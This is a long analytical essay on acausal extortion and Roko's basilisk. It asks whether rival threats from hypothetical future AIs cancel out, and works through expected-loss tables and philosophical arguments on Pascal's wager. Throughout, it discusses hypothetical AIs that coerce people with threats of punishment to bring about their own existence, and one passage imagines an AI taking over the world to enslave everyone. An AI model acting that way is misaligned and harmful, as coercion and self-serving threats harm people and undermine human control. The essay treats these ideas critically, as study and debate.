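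Dividing one's efforts among the threateners doesn't necessarily help either. In *is acausal extortion possible*, a LessWrong discussion from November 2022, one participant imagined "mad gods" with different values, each trying to influence beings in other universes. The person who started the discussion replied that acausal traders can simply divide their resources among several partners.

With ten equal threateners, the target could spend 1 unit on each demand instead of 10 on a single one. If each threatener reduced its punishment by a tenth in return, the expected loss would be 9,010, the same as if the target fully obeyed one. If every threatener insisted on full compliance, the target would still spend 10 units, and its expected loss would be 10,010. Dividing its efforts could be better than fully obeying one threatener only if threateners gave more than proportional credit for partial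 compliance.

Rival demands cancel when they are exact opposites and the target has to meet one of them. In an example from the November 2022 discussion, one alien wants a customer to order chocolate ice cream and another wants them to order vanilla. If the aliens have equal weight and threaten equal punishments, the expected loss is the same for both flavours, and the customer may as well order whichever tastes better. The person who proposed the example was not reassured, because someone might punish the customer either way, but that is a separate problem from which flavour to choose.

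Even here, the cancellation depends on what else the person can do. Suppose each alien has a weight of one in a million and threatens a loss of a billion units. Ordering either flavour has an expected loss of 1,000. If the person can also leave the shop without ordering, and both aliens would punish that, leaving has an expected loss of 2,000. The person then has a reason to order ice cream, but still no reason to prefer one flavour.

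### When rivals punish each other's helpers

The example of the two AIs does not specify what each AI would do to someone who helped neither. There are at least three possibilities. The following table gives the expected losses if each AI has a weight of one in a million and threatens a loss of a billion units, and helping either one means losing 10 units.

| Whom the AIs punish | Help A | Help B | Help neither |
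|---|---|---|---|
| Each punishes everyone who does not help it | 1,010 | 1,010 | 2,000 |
| A punishes everyone who does not help it, and B punishes only A's helpers | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| Each punishes only the other's helpers | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |

If each AI punishes everyone who does not help it, they are merely rivals, and the person should help one of them. If B punishes only A's helpers, it is a counter-threatener, and its threat cancels A's. Helping neither is then better by 10 units, the amount the person loses by helping. If each AI punishes only the other's helpers, the person can avoid all punishment by helping neither.

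The AIs' mutual hatred does not settle which of these is right. An AI that hates its rival has a motive to punish the rival's helpers, but it may also want to punish bystanders. The threats cancel only if it is more likely to punish the helpers than the bystanders.

This difference can be small if there are many rivals. Return to the ten threateners, where obeying one had an advantage of 990 units over refusing them all. Suppose that each of the other nine is slightly more likely to punish the target for serving a rival than for refusing everyone. To remove the advantage, the extra probabilities must together add 990 units to the expected loss from obeying. Each of the nine must therefore have an extra probability of

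990 ÷ (9 × 1,000,000,000) = 1.1 × 10^−7

The chance of punishment from each of the nine would rise by 11 per cent, from 1 in a million to 1.11 in a million. Obeying one threatener would then have an expected loss of 10 + 9 × 1,110 = 10,000, the same as refusing all ten.

The more rivals there are, the less extra hostility each needs to have towards another's servant. With 99 others instead of nine, an increase of 1 per cent would be enough, and with 999 it would take about 0.1 per cent. Many possible threateners can therefore support the objection, but only if most of them are more hostile to a rival's servant than to someone who serves nobody. Refusing is at least as good as every alternative only if this is also true whichever threatener the target considers obeying. If the others did not mind people serving one particular threatener, the target could still gain by obeying it.

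A large number of threateners can also strengthen the case for complying. The person who started the January 2026 discussion suggested that many possible AIs might cooperate and behave as one. If obeying any of the ten threateners satisfied the other nine, the target could avoid an expected loss of 10,000 by accepting a loss of 10. Even without full cooperation, obeying would be more advantageous if rivals were slightly more lenient towards each other's servants than towards people who refused everyone. Whether rivals are likely to treat each other's servants more leniently or more harshly depends on what they want, which can't be inferred from how many there are.

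### Dilution

Some versions of the objection rely on what can be called dilution rather than on balance. Malik's complaint that there are "too many AIs to care about a particular one" suggests that each threat is too improbable to matter, whether or not anything opposes it. In January 2026 a commenter argued similarly that all possible entities have to share whatever importance they have in total, so each gets only a little.

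Another commenter argued that anyone willing to deal acausally with one entity must be willing to deal with every entity they can conceive of, because they have no information about which ones might be dealing with them. The commenter took 10^100 as a modest estimate of the number of possibilities on each side and thought 10^(10^20) was more realistic. The expected gain would then be too close to zero to justify spending even an attojoule (10^-18 joules) of energy on thinking about it.

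The commenter did not write out the calculation, but one can reconstruct a simple version for threats. Suppose the target divides its attention equally among 10^100 possible threateners, and each threatener does the same with 10^100 possible targets. The chance that a particular threatener and a particular target single each other out is 10^−200. The expected loss from a threat of a billion units is then 10^−191 units. Giving up 10 units to avoid the threatened loss would be worthwhile only if that loss were more than 10^201 units.

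Two exactly opposed threats cancel even if both are highly probable. Dilution doesn't require opposing threats, but it works only if the weight behind each demand is small enough, given the loss the threateners could inflict.

Dilution divides a fixed total weight among more possibilities. In the example of the ten threateners, by contrast, each new threatener had the same weight as the existing ones, so the total weight grew and the advantage of obeying one did not shrink. The ten threateners had a total weight of 10 in a million and a total expected punishment of 10,000 units. If the same total weight were divided equally among 100 incompatible demands, obeying one would avert 100 units. With 1,000 demands it would avert 10 units, just enough to offset the loss from obeying, and with more than 1,000 no demand would be worth meeting.

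The total weight has an upper limit if at most one threatener can exist, because the probabilities of the possible threateners then cannot add up to more than 1. One participant in the January 2026 discussion suspected that people who take the threats seriously overlook this limit. Even if some threatener were certain to exist, a billion-unit loss divided equally among more than 100 million incompatible demands would come to less than 10 units each, so it would not be worth losing 10 units to meet any of them. But if several threateners could exist together, their probabilities could add up to more than 1, and the limit would not apply.

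The target also has to add up the weight behind each demand rather than count threateners. If threateners with a tenth of the total weight all want the same thing, that demand has a tenth of the total weight, whether there are ten of them or 10^99. The person who started the November 2022 discussion in *is acausal extortion possible* argued that alien blackmailers would probably share some practical goals, so their demands would not be randomly distributed. If so, dividing the same weight among more threateners would not reduce the weight of the demands they share.

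Dilution resembles Hájek's case of infinitely many gods, each with an infinitesimal probability. Hájek and Jackson report the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers's finding that such a probability would not always defeat the wager, because the result depends on how large the infinite reward is in comparison. Diluting finite threats has the same limitation, since a large enough loss can still matter even when its probability is small.

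The person who started the January 2026 discussion made a more basic objection to the calculation with 10^100 possibilities. The calculation would make sense if all possible acausal trades were equally likely, they argued, but there was no reason to assume that. A future AI on Earth would share a planet with the people it threatened, which should make it more relevant to them than an arbitrary mind in another universe. The commenter responded that such an AI would be causally linked to those people, so the word "acausal" should not apply to it. Even if dilution weakens threats from other universes, it may not weaken the threat in Roko's scenario, where a future AI could learn about past people from the traces they left.

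Malik received a similar reply in 2022. A commenter pointed out that nobody will create an AI by picking a mind at random from all possible minds, and that a tiny fraction of those minds have most of the probability. Suppose there are 10^100 possible threateners, but half of the total probability is divided equally among 1,000 of them. Each of the 1,000 then has a probability of 1 in 2,000, so a threat to destroy a billion units carries an expected loss of 500,000 units. The commenter granted that even a tiny fraction of all possible minds is an enormous number, and that Malik's conclusion might be correct anyway, but denied that it followed automatically from the number of possible AIs.

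## Whether some threats deserve more weight than others

If a small fraction of possible AIs have most of the probability, as Malik's critic argued, a target need not treat all threats equally. It could estimate each threat's weight and respond to those with the most. But it has a reason to comply only if there is a symmetry breaker, meaning a reason to give one threat more weight than its opposite. People who doubt the many-gods objection have proposed several.

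### From weighted favours to weighted threats

The idea of weighting comes from the LessWrong wiki article *Acausal Trade*. In its toy example, each agent can easily work out what the other wants, but most agents would have more complicated goals. An agent might then be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. According to the article, it can still consider how probable various partners are and do favours for one or more of them, "weighting its effort according to its subjective probability that the trading partner exists". The favours given and received should then balance well enough for all the agents to benefit, at least in the limit of increasing intelligence.

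In November 2022, the person who started the LessWrong discussion of acausal extortion quoted this passage to support the claim that acausal traders can divide their resources. The commenter who imagined the mad gods had suggested that someone who realises there are many such gods will stop focusing on any one of them, so a blackmailer may not bother with that person.

The wiki's rule does not carry over easily to threats. A favour to one trading partner uses up resources but does not normally offend the others, whereas obeying one threatener may provoke a counter-threatener. The target also needs to know more than how likely an agent is to exist before deciding how to respond to it. An agent that certainly exists but would punish the target whatever the target did gives it no reason to act differently, yet the rule, taken literally, would have the target devote the most effort to that agent.

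According to the wiki page *Acausal Trade*, both sides must also be smart enough to predict each other, and close enough in power for the weaker side to do something worthwhile for the stronger. Someone imagining a superintelligence may not meet either condition. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon writes that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, and that he would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying. The LessWrong wiki page *Roko's Basilisk* adds that carrying out such threats requires a lot of shared information and trust between the agents, which seems to be missing here.

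The November 2022 poster tried to avoid this difficulty by imagining that the threat comes from an alien who controls an obedient superintelligence, since a human might be able to model an alien's mind. A later commenter replied that people know nothing about aliens and can't reliably predict even other humans. An alien's mind may well be simpler than a superintelligence's, but that doesn't help someone who has no information about it.

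The person who started the January 2026 discussion gave a different answer in a LessWrong post of April 2026. They argued that the target only needs to follow the short argument that would lead a superintelligence to punish, and does not need to model the whole AI, because most of the AI's mind has no bearing on whether it punishes anyone. Even if this is right, the target also needs to know what would count as obeying, and how probable such an AI is compared with one that would punish the obedient.

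### Dividing effort between demands

Even if a target knew all the weights, dividing its effort in proportion to them would not usually be its best strategy. Suppose threatener A has a weight of three in a million and threatener B has a weight of one in a million. Each threatens a loss of a billion units, and the target has 10 units of effort to spend. Each threatener reduces its punishment by a tenth for every unit spent on its demand, regardless of what the target does for the other.

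Each unit of effort put into A's demand then averts an expected loss of 300 units, and each unit put into B's averts 100. These amounts stay the same as effort increases, so the target should put all its effort into A's demand. In general, if the averted loss rises linearly with effort, all the effort should go to the demand with the highest product of weight and threatened loss.

Dividing the effort makes sense only if returns diminish, so that the first units spent on a demand avert more loss than later ones. For example, a threatener might reduce its punishment by a fraction equal to the square root of the share of effort it receives. A quarter of the effort would then halve the punishment. The table gives the expected loss averted under each assumption.

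| Effort for A and B | Straight-line returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 9 and 1 | 2,800 | 3,162 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 2,500 | 3,098 |
| 5 and 5 | 2,000 | 2,828 |

Dividing the effort in proportion to the weights puts 7.5 units into A and 2.5 into B. If returns are linear, this averts 500 fewer units of loss than putting all the effort into A. If returns follow the square root of effort, it averts more than putting everything into A, but the best division is 9 units to A and 1 to B. When the threatened losses are equal, a proportional division is best only if returns diminish in a particular way, for example if every doubling of effort averts the same additional share of the loss. Nobody knows which returns apply, because nobody knows how a threatener would treat partial obedience.

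In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan uses a choice between two lottery tickets to show why a person should not choose each option in proportion to its odds of winning. An urn holds a million marbles, all black except for one white. The SAFE BET ticket pays a million dollars if someone draws a black marble, and the LONG SHOT ticket pays the same if the marble is white. Someone who faced this choice a million times would have no reason to take LONG SHOT even once. Like Schlesinger, Duncan thinks the better chance remains the better choice even if the prize is infinite.

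Unequal weights can also settle a choice between infinite punishments. *Exceeding Expectations* has a case in which one option gives a 9 per cent chance of an infinite loss and a 1 per cent chance of an infinite gain, and the other reverses those chances. Both options otherwise have a value of 9. Neither has a defined expected utility, but the second stochastically dominates the first, so a person who follows stochastic dominance must choose it. In most cases, a target that knew the weights of rival threats would favour a single demand.

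### What a symmetry breaker has to show

Duncan distinguishes two versions of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The ambitious version claims to defeat the wager as long as there is any chance at all of a god who saves only non-believers. Duncan rejects it, because the lottery tickets show that it matters how large the chance is. He replaces the infinite value of salvation with H, a finite number as large as anyone likes. If p is the probability of a god who saves only Christians and q is the probability of a god who saves only non-believers, Christian belief is better than non-belief only if

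p − q > f/H

where f stands for the net effect of all the ordinary, worldly gains and losses. As H grows, f/H shrinks towards zero, and the choice comes to depend on which god is more probable. For a threat and a counter-threat of equal size, the test for complying has the same form, with the cost of complying in place of f and the threatened loss in place of H.

Duncan then defends a modest version of the objection. He argues that people who lack enough evidence to decide whether God exists also lack enough to decide what God would require, so they cannot single out one requirement for salvation as the most probable. Similarly, in acausal blackmail, evidence that a certain kind of agent will exist is not evidence about what it will demand.

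To separate the two, let k be the probability that a certain kind of agent exists and punishes people according to whether they obeyed a given demand. Let a be the share of this probability that belongs to agents who would punish refusal, with the rest belonging to agents who would punish compliance. Complying then reduces the chance of punishment by

ka − k(1 − a) = k(2a − 1)

If a is one half, this is zero, however large k is. Suppose k is 1 in 1,000 and the threatened loss is a billion units. Complying then reduces the expected loss by 20,000 units if a is 51 per cent, and increases it by the same amount if a is 49 per cent. A symmetry breaker has to raise a to favour a demand, because raising only k increases the stakes without giving any reason to prefer one side.

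### Useful AIs and nearby AIs

Malik's critic argued that future AIs will not be a random sample of all possible minds because people build AIs to do useful work. Even an AI that destroys the world by making too many paperclips would first have to be good at making paperclips, which have some economic value. A mind picked at random would almost certainly do nothing useful. Malik replied that people might build the first such AI just to show that it was possible, and that it might then do whatever it wanted. Or, Malik suggested, they might build one to solve difficult problems, and it might then take over the world and punish the followers of Roko's original basilisk because it wanted to enslave everyone.

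The critic is right about the distribution, but Malik's second example shows why this doesn't settle the matter. An AI that was good at solving problems could become a threatener or a counter-threatener, and its usefulness doesn't indicate which. The argument raises *k* for AIs that people have some reason to build and lowers it for all the others, but it doesn't change *a*.

The April 2026 post repeats its author's earlier point that an AI on the same planet as its targets matters more than a mind in another universe. It adds that the basilisk could exist within a few decades of people thinking about it, and that they should not dismiss it by analogy with Pascal's mugger, whose powers come from outside the known world. An AI that engineers may be trying to build does seem to deserve more weight than a mad god.

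This fits the way professionals deal with risk. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, complains that philosophers invent gods with strange motives and arbitrary probabilities, a freedom that safety engineers at nuclear power plants don't have. An engineer who followed Franklin's advice would probably ignore the mad gods, but would also want a record of how often AIs punish people for refusing to help them or for helping a rival, and no such record exists.

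Nearness also applies to both sides in the example of two AIs that hate each other. A and B would both come from Earth, so anything that makes A more relevant than a distant alien does the same for B. In January 2026 the poster suggested that a single AI might take control of everything, leaving no rival to worry about. A commenter answered that the problem remains as long as more than one outcome is possible. If B would punish A's helpers, a person who doesn't know whether A or B will win faces the same choice, even though only one of them will exist. The commenter added that people might already be living in a simulation, in which case a threatener outside it could not be dismissed as remote.

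Some of the AIs that might come from Earth would not want to make the threat. The same commenter guessed that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group, though perhaps not a majority. If developers at least partly succeed in giving an AI the values they want, its values will be fairly close to human ones. If they fail, its values could be almost anything, so the failures would be spread over a huge range. An AI with roughly human values would have little reason to punish people for refusing to help a hostile one, and might even object to those who did help. The guess is speculative, but it is as reasonable as the assumption that nearby AIs would mostly side with the basilisk.

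### The wish to exist

A more promising reason to give some threats more weight is that AIs that disagree about everything else might all want people to help bring them into existence. An AI can do more for almost any goal if it exists, so existing is an instrumental goal, one that an agent wants because it helps with its other goals. This would add weight to the demand to help.

The January 2026 poster defended such predictions with an example from chess. People cannot predict a powerful chess program's exact moves, but they can predict that it will usually give up a pawn more readily than a queen. A commenter replied that people understand the rules of chess and have long experience of the game, but have no comparable understanding of how superintelligences would bargain with agents they cannot contact. Still, the example shows that someone can predict a few of a superior mind's preferences,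 possibly including the wish to exist, without matching its intelligence.

Malik considered this argument in 2022, writing that if all AIs share the goal, they would all benefit from a donation to AI research. He then objected that an AI could still punish people for not following it in particular, and that a small difference today could have vast effects on the future. The January 2026 commenter put the difficulty more simply: "Making one more likely makes another less likely."

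Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people will build a superintelligence, and that it is equally likely to be A or B. Some action would raise the overall chance to 51 per cent, but it would also increase A's share from half to 60 per cent. A's chance of existing would rise from 25 to 30.6 per cent, while B's would fall from 25 to 20.4. Both AIs want to exist, so A would want people to take the action and B would want them not to. B would gain from the action only if its share stayed above about 49 per cent, so the action could have hardly any effect on which AI people built.

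The poster replied that very similar AIs might not regard each other as rivals. A superintelligence that differed slightly from another might think of itself as the same being, just as someone who loses a brain cell still thinks of themselves as the same person. The commenter pointed out that if a person can make only a slight difference, the AI has no reason to threaten that person. The poster thought the AI would still care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling a universe. The commenter answered that any AI that stood to lose control would care just as much.

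The poster's two replies are compatible if AIs fall into large groups and each AI is content for any member of its own group to exist. Groups would still make opposite demands about an action that helped one at the expense of another. The poster expected most of the groups to cooperate, which would help if true, but a shared wish to exist does not ensure cooperation, just as two companies that both want to survive may still compete for the same customers.

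A commenter in the same discussion suggested that some AIs might regret having been created. There might be fewer of them than AIs that were glad to exist, but their preference could be much stronger. Since the target has to multiply the probability of each threat by the size of the loss, a few AIs that threatened very severe punishments could offset many that threatened milder ones.

Even if every AI wanted to exist, a target who wanted to obey one would need to know which actions would lead to that AI rather than another. When the commenter asked what the AI would want people to do, the poster answered only that it would want whatever made it more likely to exist. The November 2022 poster had accepted that the required action could be almost anything, including leaving the front door open on a Wednesday night, if the distant consequences happened to suit the blackmailer.

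The wish to exist therefore favours a demand only if complying would clearly help nearly every possible AI. It might add weight to a very general demand, such as not preventing people from ever building advanced AI. It adds much less to a demand to help a particular AI, because that AI's rivals would want the opposite.

### Simple threats and inverted threats

Another argument is that a plain threat is simpler than one that reverses it, because describing the counter-threatener seems to require describing the original threat and then adding something to it. The January 2026 poster thought an AI that punishes people for not helping it was more likely than one that punishes people for obeying the first AI. The poster also doubted that every AI has an exact opposite. For example, the exact opposite of an AI that wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets would be hard to specify,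 and it could not get its way just by making other kinds of planets.

A small difference in complexity would be enough to stop rival threats from cancelling out. Under the complexity-based prior in *Pascal's Mugging*, a single extra bit would leave the counter-threatener with half the threatener's weight. If the threat is a one in a million chance of losing a billion units, and complying means losing 10, the counter-threatener would need 99 per cent of the threatener's weight to make complying no longer worthwhile.

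Many improbable counter-threateners could together make up the difference in probability, but only if they outnumbered any additional threateners making the original demand by enough, and nobody has shown that they do.

A more direct answer is that a counter-threatener, B, can have its own goals and oppose A's helpers because A's success would get in its way. It does not have to be an inverted copy of A. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with ice could oppose one that wanted water planets, though neither goal is the reverse of the other. The commenter argued that many possible AIs would have this sort of incentive to act against people who give in to the basilisk. B's goals might take no longer to describe than A's, and the hostility would follow from the conflict between them.

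Motive favours plain threats to some extent. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* remarked that there is no obvious reason for the mugger to torture people only if he does receive the money. This is convincing for the mugger, who asked for the money and gains by getting it, but less so for AIs that compete to exist, because B loses if people help A and so has an obvious reason to oppose those who do.

Differences of a few bits are also too small to rely on, because a description's length depends on the programming language used to write it, and changing the language can reverse which of two descriptions is shorter. Simplicity gives a fairly good reason to discount an exact inversion that has no motive behind it, but little reason to think that A's threat outweighs those of its natural rivals.

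### The best-known threat

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that stands out enough that people are likely to settle on it without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a city, for example, might both go to the main railway station. The January 2026 poster argued that the simplest form of Roko's basilisk stands out because far more people have thought about it than about any alternative. A future AI looking for a threat that past people might have foreseen would then have a reason to settle on that one.

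The commenter replied that fame among largely clueless humans would have very little effect on which AI comes to exist, because that would depend on how the technology developed, which nobody can foresee. The poster agreed but thought that fame could affect what an AI chose to do once it existed. This is a better argument, since a threat can influence only people who have thought of it, and more people have thought of the basilisk than of AI B.

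But a well-known threat is an attractive choice only if people tend to obey it, and few of those who have heard of the basilisk seem to have been persuaded. Many of them have also heard the counter-threat, that another AI might punish the obedient. And what stands out to humans may not stand out to superintelligences. The commenter thought people have almost no idea what a focal point between superintelligences would look like, if there is one at all.

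Raemon's post quotes an alternative from Andrew Critch, who argues that widespread practices tend to become focal points for what agents agree to treat as right. He expects agents that reason about one another at a distance to look for values that very many of them could accept, much as moral philosophers do, rather than seek a deal with one particular partner. If Critch is right, the focal point might be a general rule about how agents should behave, and the basilisk's fame on one web forum would matter little.

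Some philosophers make a similar appeal to fame in the debate over Pascal's wager, favouring gods that people have long worshipped. Duncan accepts that the New Testament gives a god who saves only Christians an advantage, since no scripture describes a god who saves only sceptics. But he questions how large the advantage is, because the Gospels contain inconsistencies and were written decades after the events by people who had not witnessed them. The basilisk's fame is even weaker evidence, because it comes from a forum post by someone who had no contact with the AI he described, and from the attention the post received after Yudkowsky deleted it.

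### Whether any demand comes out ahead

Usefulness and nearness make AIs from Earth more important than other threateners, but they don't give any particular demand more weight. The wish to exist, simplicity and fame affect what an agent might demand. The wish to exist has the strongest support of the three, but only for demands so general that almost every possible AI would benefit. For the demand in Roko's scenario, to help one AI come into existence, all three give at most a slight advantage, which natural rivals could cancel or reverse.

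The January 2026 poster thought the probabilities were more likely to add up in favour of obeying than to cancel out. The commenter found the poster's scenario no more plausible than the one with two hostile AIs, and thought neither was compelling because nobody has a good model of the subject. On the arguments they gave, the commenter has the better case, because the poster showed that the threats might be unequal but not that the inequality favoured obedience.

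Duncan goes further in discussing Pascal's wager, claiming that a responsible person should not judge a god who saves only Christians to be any more probable than one who saves only non-believers. A target of acausal blackmail who could say the same of a threatener and its counter-threateners would have no reason to comply. But failing to find a reason to rank one threat above another does not show that they are equal, and when the threatened loss is large, a very small inequality is enough to justify complying. If k is 1 in 1,000, the threatened loss is a billion units, and complying means a loss of 10, the target should comply whenever a is above 50.0005 per cent. None of the arguments about symmetry breakers can fix a that precisely.

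## What to do when the weights are unknown

Many people who raise the many-gods objection claim only that nobody knows what threateners would want, not that opposite threats are equally serious. In the November 2022 discussion, the commenter who imagined the mad gods argued that aliens could not coerce people who had no idea what the aliens wanted. Cancellation depends on probabilities, so anyone who argues from ignorance to cancellation needs a rule for turning a lack of information into probabilities.

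### The principle of indifference

The best-known rule of this kind is the principle of indifference. *Cluelessness*, by Hilary Greaves, states it as the rule that a person whose evidence favours none of several mutually exclusive possibilities should give them all the same probability. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should give heads a probability of one half. Similarly, a target with no idea whether an agent would punish refusal or compliance should think each equally likely. The threats then cancel, and refusing is better because complying means giving something up.

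But the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of a red book is one half. If they are "red", "blue", "yellow" and so on, it is much lower.

The same thing happens with threats. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent exists and punishes people according to whether they obeyed a demand. The threatened loss is a billion units, and complying means losing 10. The table shows three ways to list what the agent might be like, with equal probability for each item on a list.

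| Possibilities on the list | Share that punish refusal | Net value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes refusal; punishes compliance | 1/2 | −10 |
| Punishes refusal because it wants to exist; punishes compliance because it is a rival; punishes compliance because it regrets being created | 1/3 | −333,343 |
| Punishes refusal because it wants to exist; punishes refusal because it thinks the threat does good; punishes compliance because it is a rival | 2/3 | 333,323 |

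Nothing makes any of these lists the natural one, so indifference alone cannot tell the target what to do.

Another participant in the 2022 discussion counted possibilities in this way to reassure the person who started it. That person had complained that, with so many gods, people would be tortured whatever they did. The commenter replied that one can imagine infinitely many gods who reward everyone, infinitely many who torture everyone, and infinitely many realities with no god. If the three kinds are treated as equally likely, the chance of a good or neutral outcome is two-thirds.

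This is a fair reply to the claim that torture is certain, but the figure of two-thirds is arbitrary. An infinite collection has no fixed proportions until someone chooses an order for counting its members. Counting one good god, one bad god and one godless reality at a time gives two-thirds, but counting one good god, two bad gods and one godless reality gives one half. The figure also has no bearing on whether to obey a demand, because gods who treat everyone alike give no reason to obey or refuse. The commenter soon stopped relying on it and argued that a real god would probably have left evidence, so the neutral case was much more likely than the others.

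For aliens, the commenter rejected counting altogether. They wrote that it would be an illogical guess to call hostile aliens more common than kind ones, and just as illogical to call them equally common. They concluded that people should not act on scenarios they know nothing about. This avoids the arbitrary figure, but doing nothing is still refusing, which is what a threatener would punish. Being unable to compare complying with refusing does not show that refusing is better.

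### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves discusses a similar problem about the remote effects of ordinary actions. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. Greaves argues that such effects don't cancel out over time. When many independent effects are randomly good or bad, their total tends to get further from zero as their number grows.

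Suppose there are 10,000 threateners, each equally likely to punish refusal or compliance, independently of the rest. One side will typically outnumber the other by about 80. With a million threateners, the typical gap is about 800, so a large number of threateners does not ensure a balance. The threats still cancel in expectation because the target doesn't know which side is larger, but only if it is right to give each side the same probability.

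Greaves thinks that equal probabilities are right in cases of what she calls simple cluelessness. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is a precisely matching and equally plausible story in which not helping her does. She defends this against the philosopher James Lenman, who rejects the principle of indifference because it gives inconsistent answers. She concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies. But she points out that medical statistics often assume that no result is favoured in advance, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's interpretation of a test.

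In complex cluelessness, a person has some reasons to think that one action would have much better remote effects, different reasons to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments don't mirror each other, and Greaves argues that each conclusion isn't 50 per cent probable just because the arguments are inconclusive.

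Some acausal threats fit the simple case, such as the two aliens' opposite demands about chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Even if aliens share some practical goals, nobody can say which flavour would serve those goals.

The AI in Roko's scenario demands help in bringing it into existence. Most AIs would want to exist, which is a reason to expect punishment for refusing, while the interests of rival AIs are a reason to expect punishment for complying. These reasons aren't symmetrical and nobody knows how to weigh them, so this looks like complex cluelessness. Not knowing the weights is therefore a reason to treat rival threats as cancelling out mainly when the demand is arbitrary, and a much weaker reason in Roko's case.

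*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, even the ice cream threats might not cancel.

### Giving the weights a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Many philosophers therefore think a person can have an imprecise probability, such as 10 to 80 per cent. More exactly, the person has a set of probability functions, each assigning exact probabilities, and favours none of them over the others.

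Suppose the target can say only that a threat and its counter-threat each have a weight between 0.5 and 2 in a million. Each threatens a loss of a billion units, and complying means losing 10.

| Weight of the threat (per million) | Weight of the counter-threat (per million) | Net value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1,510 |
| 1 | 1 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1,490 |

If the weights were exactly equal, the loss of 10 units from complying would be enough to make refusing better. With the weights unknown, refusing would be better across the whole range only if that loss were more than 1,500 units.

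This result depends on the two weights varying independently. Suppose instead that the target has no idea how probable such agents are but is sure they are equally likely to punish refusal or compliance. The two weights then rise and fall together, and the net value of complying is always −10, so the target should refuse.

What the target may do when the weights vary independently depends on the decision rule. Greaves considers three:

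- **Liberal:** an option is permissible unless another option has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The target may either comply or refuse.
- **Restrictive:** an option is permissible only if no other option has a higher expected value on any probability function in the set. Neither complying nor refusing is permissible.
- **Supervaluational:** an option is definitely permissible if it passes the liberal test, and definitely impermissible if every probability function favours some alternative. Otherwise, there is no fact of the matter.

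As Greaves words the supervaluational rule, both options would be permissible here, just as they are under the liberal rule. But in her discussion she treats their status as indeterminate, which requires that an option be definitely permissible only if it is best on every probability function.

 On that reading, it is indeterminate whether the target may comply and indeterminate whether it may refuse.

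A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst expected loss. The worst expected loss is 2,000 units from refusing and 2,010 from complying, so the target should refuse. But this result depends on the two ranges having the same upper limit. If the threat's weight could be as high as 2.02 in a million, the worst expected loss from refusing would be 2,020 and the target should comply. A target that can't estimate the weights is unlikely to know their upper limits to within 1 per cent.

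Greaves points out that many everyday decisions, such as whether to have children or which job to accept, also involve conflicting reasons that are hard to weigh. Most people make these decisions somewhat arbitrarily and are not especially troubled by it. A person who can't compare rival threats may be in a less unusual position than it seems.

### The case for exact probabilities

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities, because no acceptable rule connects them to action. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10 to 80 per cent and hears in advance that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

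- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A is favourable if the probability of rain is below 60 per cent, and Bet B is favourable if it is above 40 per cent. Anyone with an exact probability will therefore want at least one of them. But the range of 10 to 80 per cent spans both thresholds, so the liberal rule allows the person to reject A, then B, and miss a certain $5.

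The target of a threat could do something similar. Suppose it can comply on Monday, losing 10 units, and undo this on Tuesday, losing another 10, and that threateners care only about the final result. With the weights in the earlier table, the liberal rule permits each step, but after both steps the target has lost 20 units and threateners treat it as if it had never complied.

Elga considers several ways to prevent such losses. A person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, but the midpoint is as arbitrary as any other exact figure. They could narrow the range after each choice, but then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence. Or they could plan to accept Bet B after rejecting Bet A. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan, since Bet B pays the same whether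 or not they rejected Bet A.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that the cautious rule escapes his argument. A person who follows it and thinks ahead will see that if they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B and be certain to gain. One drawback is that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make a series of choices, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still choose reasonably.

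Elga's argument is a serious problem for the liberal rule, but it doesn't rescue the many-gods objection. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different exact probabilities. In the earlier example of an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and punishing people, one person might think it 50.1 per cent likely to punish refusal rather than compliance, and another 49.9 per cent. Complying would have a net value of 1,990 units for the first person and −2,010 for the second, so exact probabilities would lead the first to comply and the second to refuse.

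### Threats nobody has thought of

So far, the target has had a list of possible threateners. It may also face threats it has never imagined, a problem philosophers call unawareness. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) examines this problem for people who want to do the most good overall. He groups everything they have failed to think of into a "catch-all" hypothesis and argues that they have very little basis for estimating its effect.

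The possibilities people think of are not a random sample. DiGiovanni suggests that a bias towards action might make people notice hypotheses that favour intervening, while some kinds of risk aversion might do the opposite. People's interests, reading and social circles also affect what occurs to them. He argues that not knowing the overall direction of these biases is no reason to think they cancel out.

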